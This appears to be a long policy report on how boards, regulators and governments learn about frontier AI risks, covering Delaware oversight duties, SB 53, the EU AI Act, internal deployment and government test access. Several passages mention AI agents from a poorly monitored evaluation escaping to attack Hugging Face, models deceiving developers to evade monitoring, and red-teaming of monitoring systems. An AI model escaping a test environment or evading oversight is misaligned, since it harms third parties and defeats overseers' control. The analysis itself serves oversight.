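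The version a director reads also matters, because the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report was more precise than the public one. An executive whose aims differ from the board's might prefer to give directors the vaguer version. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but a board could avoid the problem by always asking for the private version.

Google, Meta and xAI publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, but the frameworks assign decisions to managers and internal councils. Alphabet's and Meta's directors also oversee very large businesses in advertising and other fields, so they have less time for frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him, so a Meta director could receive every safety finding and still have little power to act on it.

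California's SB 53 gives directors one way to learn of staff warnings without relying on the chief executive to pass them on. Large frontier developers must let employees covered by the law report dangers anonymously through an internal process, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

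A quarterly report would have been too slow to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which came two weeks after the June alert. The anonymous process could do more for earlier warnings, like the e-mails two OpenAI employees sent to executives months before the attack. But those employees wrote to the executives directly, and the law guarantees directors access only to warnings sent through the anonymous process.

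### What the law expects of directors

Most frontier developers are Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, is an exception because it moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Delaware law gives directors a broad right to inspect their company's books and records for purposes related to their role. OpenAI's directors could therefore have demanded documents about ChatGPT in 2022, but this right was little help because they didn't know a release was coming.

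Directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Caremark had paid about $250 million after authorities accused it of illegally paying doctors for referrals, and shareholders blamed the directors for failing to notice. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need.

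In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings. A shareholder has to show bad faith in either case, so directors who set up a mediocre system and paid reasonable attention to it will usually win.

Three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell, a Texas company. Blue Bell had safety manuals and regular inspections, and managers had received test results showing contamination. But the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results to directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the directors go ahead, because safety was essential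 to a company that made only ice cream. A Delaware judge let a similar claim against Boeing's directors proceed in 2021.

An AI company could resemble Blue Bell if its staff tested models carefully but no one was required to tell the board the results. A company with a safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes is much safer legally, even if the committee hears a misleading account. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. The duty therefore depends more on whether directors honestly tried to stay informed than on whether the information was accurate.

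Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty to lawbreaking, and have been reluctant to punish directors for business risks that turned out badly. Releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so ignoring a framework could be illegal as well as a bad decision.

The claim belongs to the company, and shareholders usually bring it on the company's behalf, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot bring it. A private company may have few investors, and they may be too friendly with its management to sue. Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were moving towards stock-market listings, which would give them many more shareholders who could sue.

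The board that dismissed Altman belonged to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a chief executive acts unacceptably by failing to give such a board complete and reliable information. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was necessary, the board could not have accepted that either, even if the model had proved safe.

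Schizer was describing customary practice and took no view on whether those events had happened. Musk's lawyers, who had paid him an estimated $300,000 to $375,000 by then, supplied the facts he assumed. But his point about safe outcomes is sound, because a board that judged executives only by results would learn about a missing review only after something went wrong.

### Auditors who report to the board

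Jonas Schuett proposed a remedy in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board instead of the chief executive, and they check whether the company's risk management works. Banks and other large companies commonly have them, and Schuett argued that AI developers should adopt the practice instead of inventing a new one.

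He used the Three Lines Model, a standard division of responsibility. At an AI developer, researchers and product teams manage the risks of their own work, and safety and compliance specialists advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who are independent of both groups, tell the board whether those groups are doing their jobs. Before OpenAI's June alert, an auditor could have checked whether on-call staff knew when to stop a test and whom to tell, but wouldn't have decided whether the test should continue.

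A second route to the board can make a large difference if it is independent. In the earlier invented example, only about 41% of bad news got past four managers. If auditors separately found and reported half of all serious problems, the board would hear of about 70%, because it would miss a problem only when both routes failed. There would be no gain if the auditors saw only the documents that managers had already chosen to pass up to the board.

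Schuett also suggested that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. This would help an employee who doesn't know any directors and fears that executives already disagree with them. At OpenAI, auditors could have taken the warning about weak monitoring to directors and tested whether it was right, without having to decide whether to overrule the executives.

Schuett acknowledged several drawbacks to audits. They slow down work, because staff have to explain and document what they do. Senior management may also gain control over the auditors, for instance by influencing their pay or promotions, while the board still believes they are independent. Auditors may not be skilled enough to notice a bad safety practice. People who can judge a frontier model's tests are scarce, and a company may have to take them away from safety research. Giving auditors access to sensitive work also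 increases the risk of theft.

Audits seem worth these drawbacks for companies that run hundreds of thousands of tests, particularly if auditors focus on whether serious alerts reach the right people. Checking this is easier than checking whether a model is safe, and requires less access to secret methods. However, auditors are unlikely to find a danger that nobody in the company knows how to test for.

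### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that promises something similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The "super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's new name for AI.

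Under the accord, companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team would check that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the controls. An independent board committee would "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

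If companies follow that last provision, directors will no longer have to rely on the chief executive's summary. The accord also covers training, so it applies earlier than a right to delay a release. But it makes the internal team responsible for both checking the controls and making sure that someone fixes them, while Schuett's proposal would separate those jobs. A team that has approved a repair may be slow to report that the repair failed.

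The promises in the accord are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called the accord morally binding. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that it also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and to consider that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

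| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are in an awkward order, because companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The committees are due to meet by the same day the standards are due, so their first meetings may be mostly about plans. Because companies only "aim" to hold those meetings by 31 January, missing the date would not clearly break even a voluntary promise.

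Who chooses the auditor matters as much as the deadline, because managers who pick and pay an auditor can replace one who criticises them. Since 2002, federal law has made the board's audit committee responsible for choosing and paying the financial auditor of any company listed in the United States. AI companies could give the committee the same responsibility for safety audits, and let auditors meet it without executives present.

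Even a voluntary report could have legal consequences. Committee members who have received a clear written warning would have trouble claiming later that they did not know, and in a Delaware company, consciously failing to respond could breach their duty of oversight. This gives directors a reason to act on reports. It may also tempt some to prefer oral or vague briefings, so a company should record when and in what form it gave directors a finding.

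Such a record would help show what boards knew about the incidents of 2026. The accounts of OpenAI's warnings in May and June do not show when directors heard of either warning or of the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gives no dates for board briefings either. A director who learned of OpenAI's alert on 28 June could have pressed the company to stop the evaluation, while one who learned of it after 13 July could only have helped decide how to respond to the attack.

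## What must developers tell governments by law?

Directors can demand documents from their own company, but officials can demand them only if a law gives them that power. California and the European Union already have reporting laws for frontier developers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. The United States has no equivalent federal law, although it had a federal reporting rule for about fifteen months.

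### Who reports what, and when

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessment of that risk. Developers send other information privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. Unlike SB 53, the act requires a register of developers, and its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter.

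The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out in detail how to comply. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy the European Commission another way.

| Law | What the government receives | Office | Deadline | Public? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
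| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Summaries: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summaries are confidential; companies publish frameworks and model reports | $1 million per violation |
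| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a statement that registers the developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. Summaries: every three months. Registration: before work on a frontier model in the state | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, duties since August 2025 | Notice that a model has passed the threshold; a safety framework; a detailed Model Report; serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office; incidents also to national authorities | Notice: two weeks. Model Report: normally by the time the model goes on the market. Incidents: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly not; signatories publish summaries where these help to reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

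Illinois's SB 315 follows a similar pattern. Unlike California, though, Illinois will require developers to have their compliance independently audited every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules. An auditor could compare a company's claims with the tests behind them. Californian officials receive only summaries and, as Kwon and Casper note, have no independent way to verify them.

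What developers must report depends largely on what counts as an incident. In California, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the threshold that also applies to staff warnings, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

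An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, would probably have to fit that last category. A company could dispute nearly every part of the definition, such as whether the agents deceived anyone or only used an opening that staff had left.

The deadlines also start only once the developer discovers the incident. Neither state law prescribes particular tests, so a company that doesn't look for problems may have nothing to report. As in Dye's theory of withheld results, when a company reports nothing, officials can't tell whether it has anything to disclose.

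California could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for one violation, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. The publicity might hurt the company more than California's fine, but only if somebody discovers the violation.

### A model that officials have never heard of

Officials normally establish that a law covers an activity, then require the company to hand over information, and then judge whether it has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal deployment. Whether a law covers a model can depend on how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and how staff use it. But officials may have no power to demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. By contrast, they can learn a lot about a released model from users, researchers and competitors.

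Suppose a large developer in San Francisco finishes training a model in March 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model has fewer safeguards than the ones the company sells, and the company has no plans to release it. Two hundred researchers use it to write code and launch training runs for its successor.

California's law does cover this model. The company's framework has to address risks from internal use, and it must review its risk assessments when it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" internally. But the law doesn't define "extensively", so the company could delay the review by saying that its researchers were still experimenting. Its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services should cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't have to include test data or methods. The company wouldn't have to publish a report on the model until a third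 party got access.

The summary might also come too late to give officials a head start. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published its system card. If a company reports every 91 days and internal use can begin at any point in that cycle, a report has about a 46% chance of falling due within those 42 days.

The model may also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily in February while giving it new tools. Each change may look too small to report, but together they make a large difference.

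California would know to expect summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no register of developers, so it could overlook one that had never released anything. A developer funded by investors might also have revenue below $500 million. It then wouldn't owe any summaries, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

New York's register solves part of this problem. The company would have to file a statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. Officials would then know that the company existed, but not that it had this model. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If all the researchers and servers were elsewhere, the company could argue that it did not have to report to New York.

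European law is harder to apply. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, based on recital 97, an explanatory passage in the AI Act. The recital counts a model as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can mean the provider's own use. So the act might apply if the developer's staff in Dublin used the model through a coding tool, but probably not if nobody in the EU used it.

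The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The San Francisco company would probably cite the exception, and the Commission would probably cite the sentence on systemic risk.

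Kwon and Casper expect that, for an internal model, the Commission would mainly see the company's general safety framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. But they also read the recital to mean that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, in which case the company should owe the detailed report as well.

Illinois's audits could reveal the model if the auditor checked how the company handled internal use. But the audits don't start until 2028, at least nine months after the researchers began using the model.

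The circular problem is clearest in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced and Congress has not passed. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from the developers it covers, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model outside the company without complying, but this would not deter a company that wants to use its model only internally.

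### The federal rule of 2023

The United States once avoided much of this problem by requiring reports about training instead of release. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and how the model did in tests where people tried to make it misbehave.

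Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, which gave officials another way to find a developer they had missed. Under this rule, the department would have known about the San Francisco model before the researchers started using it, assuming the company complied.

In September 2024, the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly and required them to cover work planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the regulation.

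### What a useful report would contain

SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but doesn't specify which facts about an internal model they should include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list. It counts a model as internal even if the model is also on sale, provided that staff use it for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. GPT-6 Astra would therefore still count after its release if OpenAI's researchers kept using it for such work. Under a narrower definition, a company could drop a model from its reports on the day it started selling access, even if the model's riskiest use was still internal.

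| Heading | What developers would disclose | What officials could judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones and where they are much stronger; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing that goes to running them | How quickly internal models are improving, and in which dangerous fields |
| Usage | The kinds of task; whether models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How much damage an internal accident could do |
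| Safety mitigations | The safeguards in place; how staff tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how well people can monitor the model | Whether the safeguards are likely to work |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; which behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond; how it reviews its practices | Whether anybody is responsible for acting on a warning |

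Developers would publish only general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors. They would report test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that tests of research skill can be expensive to run, and that the best models may soon score too highly for the results to be very informative. The other information developers report would then matter more, since learning that a developer's models now work for days without a human is useful whatever they score.

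Charnock and colleagues also discuss reasons not to disclose. Besides the usual commercial and security concerns, rivals who learn that a company is shifting towards internal research may speed up their own, and a misaligned model could use details of the safeguards to evade them. Confidential reports reduce these risks. But they don't help a company that fears the regulator's own reaction. Charnock and colleagues accept that they can't remove that fear, and argue that companies benefit from finding a bad practice before it causes an accident.

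The governance questions would have been useful before the attack on Hugging Face, when two OpenAI employees were warning executives that tests were poorly monitored. Officials could have asked what the company would do if agents reached the internet, and later compared the answer with what its on-call staff did in June. But the company would have written the answer itself, and its executives might have sincerely described the monitoring as good enough.

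Even an honest company can't report faults it doesn't know about, but outsiders can find some of them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Disclosures are therefore more useful if someone outside the company can test a few of them.

### What the federal bills would tell the government

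Three federal proposals under discussion in late 2026 would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ in what information the regulator would get and when.

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. They would know about the San Francisco model before the two hundred researchers could use it, without having to rely on the company's summary. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says developers would also have to report incidents.

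Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks the best models can handle kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time, so officials might begin work with methods designed for much weaker systems.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would check the model and give the government their findings by the time it decided on the release. That is early enough to protect customers, but a company that never sought approval might never trigger the check.

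The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Saxena reported that the July version would make developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents. The June draft defined incidents more broadly than California's law does. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says developers would have to tell CAISI about stolen weights, failed safeguards or loss of control, and doesn't mention injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much more likely to count as an incident under that draft than under California's law.

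CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a narrower draft by Anthropic. Independent evaluators would periodically assess a developer and its models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to tell the Commerce Department of any imminent risk that met the threshold of harm in California's law. The department would hear promptly about an emergency, but this duty wouldn't give it the earlier results that might show one developing.

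In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's.

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but it's unclear how they will approach AI.

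### What companies must tell investors

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in autumn 2026, which KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) said was set to be the largest ever. A company that sells shares to the public must describe in its prospectus the material factors that make the investment risky. Investors can sue if the prospectus contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law requires.

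A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, American courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Danger to other people matters in this test mainly when it could harm the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

Suppose a safety finding implies a 0.1% chance that a model will cause $100 billion in damage, of which the company would eventually pay $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected share is $5 million. Courts don't apply the materiality test this mechanically, and investors might care a great deal about a small chance of ruin. Still, a finding can matter much more to the public than to shareholders. The same finding may be material for Anthropic but not for Alphabet, which earns most of its money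 from other businesses.

Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. This warns prospective investors about what could happen but doesn't reveal what staff have seen in any particular model. A company can usually leave details of unreleased models and test results out of a prospectus unless they are material and the law requires them, or omitting them would make another statement misleading.

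Companies can be sued for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company would run a similar legal risk if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape their test environment when it knew that some already had.

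A listed company must update investors in regular reports and announce certain events sooner, but it has no general duty to publish every important fact immediately. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that staying silent about a fact breaches a central provision of the main anti-fraud rule only if the silence makes something else the company said misleading.

A rule adopted by the US securities regulator in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information, so it might not apply if the company's AI agents broke into somebody else's systems. The company could still have to disclose a resulting lawsuit or a large loss of business.

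Securities filings are at least public, so a member of Congress or a foreign official can read them on the same day as an investor. SB 53's summaries of internal risk, by contrast, reach other officials only if California passes them on.

### Compliance so far

Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but they can't easily check whether it has filed a confidential report. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of incident reports that don't identify the companies. These may show how many incidents developers reported, but not whether developers reported every incident they had to.

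In an early dispute over SB 53, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had complied. The group could make its accusation because the framework and the system card were public, whereas summaries of internal risk are not.

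*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California still has to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incidents deserve attention first. One of the paper's thirteen writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which files them.

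California may tighten its rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the state recommended ongoing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies. State Senator Josh Becker has also proposed requiring major developers to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety, publish the figures and have an independent party verify them. Officials would then know how much safety work a company was doing, but not what that work had found.

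The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it requested information that month. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a request puts more pressure on the company than a letter from a legislator does. But a request doesn't show that a company has broken the law, and the Commission still has to know enough about a model to ask the right questions.

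## Which governments, and which officials, learn of a new capability first?

Most legal duties to report begin with a release or an incident, so officials who rely on those reports hear about a new model late. Some officials hear earlier because the developer chooses to tell them. In 2026, these officials mostly worked for the executive branches of the US and British governments. EU officials waited months for access to a family of models that British officials had begun testing by April. The public knows much less about what legislators heard than about what executive officials heard.

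### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced that the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with the companies to measure and reduce risks, and suggest ways to make their models safer. The agreements are voluntary, so they give the institute no power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

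UK AISI works on similar terms. It belongs to a government department but isn't a regulator, and developers decide whether to let it test their models.

According to OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with the two centres, UK AISI received prototypes of the company's safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models that don't refuse requests, and the reasoning of the system that watches for misuse. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws that could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

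Officials often see a model only after the public does. By April 2026, UK AISI had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. NIST's announcement tied early access to public release, so a model a company keeps for itself, like OpenAI's mathematics model, might fall outside the agreement. Companies can give more access than they promised, though. Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale.

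The centres don't publish everything they learn. In a 2024 description of its approach, UK AISI said it would keep its methods confidential to stop anyone gaming the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. That May, it published test results for five models without naming them. Readers could learn roughly what the best models could do, but not which company had the weakest safeguards.

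Testers who depend on a developer's consent also have a reason to be tactful, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse access to its next model. CAISI didn't face that risk when it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, because anyone could download them. This doesn't show that either centre has ever softened a finding about an American model, but the incentive to do so is a weakness of any arrangement that the developer can end.

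### Claude Mythos from April to September

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. The table shows outside access to the Mythos models from that date. It draws on The Decoder's article and three later reports: Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

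| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whose decision it was |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations | Anthropic's |
| 13 April | UK AISI published an assessment of the model | Anthropic's to give access, UK AISI's to publish |
| Mid-April | Of eight European cyber agencies that Politico asked, only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model | Anthropic's |
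| Late May | Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Anthropic's, after EU lobbying |
| By 19 June | The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals | The US government's |
| 26 June | The US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions | The US government's |
| By 10 September | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic's and the EU's, within US restrictions |
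| By 10 September | ENISA was not getting the newer Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI reportedly had not got it either | Not publicly known |

Anthropic was in talks with US officials about Mythos Preview around the time of the announcement, and Constantin lists the US government among the roughly 200 organisations that had the model by June.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI had tested the model and had already acted on what it found. In its published assessment, the institute called the model a significant advance over earlier ones but could not be sure that it could break into well-defended systems.

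Most European officials had much less information. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, told Politico that Mythos raised questions of national and European security. The BSI had gained some insight into how the model worked from talks with Anthropic. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The Commission's AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, but nobody would tell Politico whether they had discussed Mythos, so some officials in Brussels may have known more than they could say.

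The Decoder attributed the gap mainly to expertise. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and could pay more than standard government salaries. The AI Office had over 125 staff in total, but in autumn 2025 it still had key leadership posts to fill, and its hiring process took months. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, also gave a legal reason: Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market, where it would have had binding obligations.

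A shortage of experts is a good explanation for the lack of access in April, but a poor one for the delay over the summer. By late May, Anthropic was willing to give ENISA access, and the two sides spent months arguing over its type and scope. The Commerce Department's order, which cited national security, then made an agreement harder to reach. It applied to foreign nationals whether or not they had the skill to test the model.

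The order also affected Americans. Anthropic switched off a less powerful version of Mythos that it had released more widely than the preview. Some early users of the preview, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept their access. Constantin reported that ENISA was cut off, but ENISA was probably still negotiating then, so it may have lost an offer rather than existing access.

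When the US government eased the order on 26 June, the more than 100 approved institutions were American and included government agencies. Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions were still waiting, but did not say how much of ENISA's delay came from the order and how much from the argument over terms, which had begun earlier.

On 10 September, 150 days after UK AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. He also said that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it would have more than doubled in those 150 days.

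The evidence that UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 is weaker, because it comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. If that person was right, neither expertise nor a good relationship with a developer guarantees access. Anthropic declined to comment, and Bloomberg does not say whether the company or the US government made the decision. UK AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so any exclusion had ended by then.

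In April, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Two months later, the US government took part of that decision away from Anthropic. Its intervention left European officials with less access than the company had been willing to give them.

### What allies can learn without access

Governments can share conclusions about a model without sharing the model or the test results. In June, the same month as the export order, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected the hacking abilities of the best restricted models to become widely available within a year. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models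 months away*.

The statement did not cite any secret evidence. The agencies may have shared some privately, but a reader can't tell whether all five had seen test results or some had relied on the others' judgement. A Canadian minister could act on the warning by telling hospitals to fix their software sooner, but could not use it to check whether a particular model was as dangerous as its developer said.

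Germany and France are not in the Five Eyes, so their agencies may depend more on what companies tell them directly. An EU country could also learn from ENISA's tests, if the terms of ENISA's access allow the agency to share the results.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026, officials and companies disclosed a finding about cryptography, the use of mathematics to protect information such as bank transactions and private messages. The finding affected every country because most of the world uses the same few cryptographic methods.

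OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST approved to withstand future quantum computers.

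They did not publish the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether "promptly" meant days or weeks, or how long officials had known when they warned the public. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, but this doesn't show that anyone in his administration knew of the weaknesses by then, because governments had been preparing for quantum computers for years.

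The public heard about the findings in an order that made them hard to understand. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published separate, theoretical results about a type of post-quantum cryptography. According to Sen, in *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, the company had first shown these results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

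A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's paper, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many readers could reasonably have assumed that the NSA meant the paper. The official would not name the companies behind the discovery, but OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves three days later.

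The warnings also seemed to disagree about how serious the danger was.

| Date | Who issued the statement | Main audience | Description of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | Operators and suppliers of classified and military networks | "A significant threat", alongside quantum computing |
| 2 December | NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Industry and the public | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
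| 2 December | Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare | Organisations that use encryption | "It's a big deal" and urgent |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | The public | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

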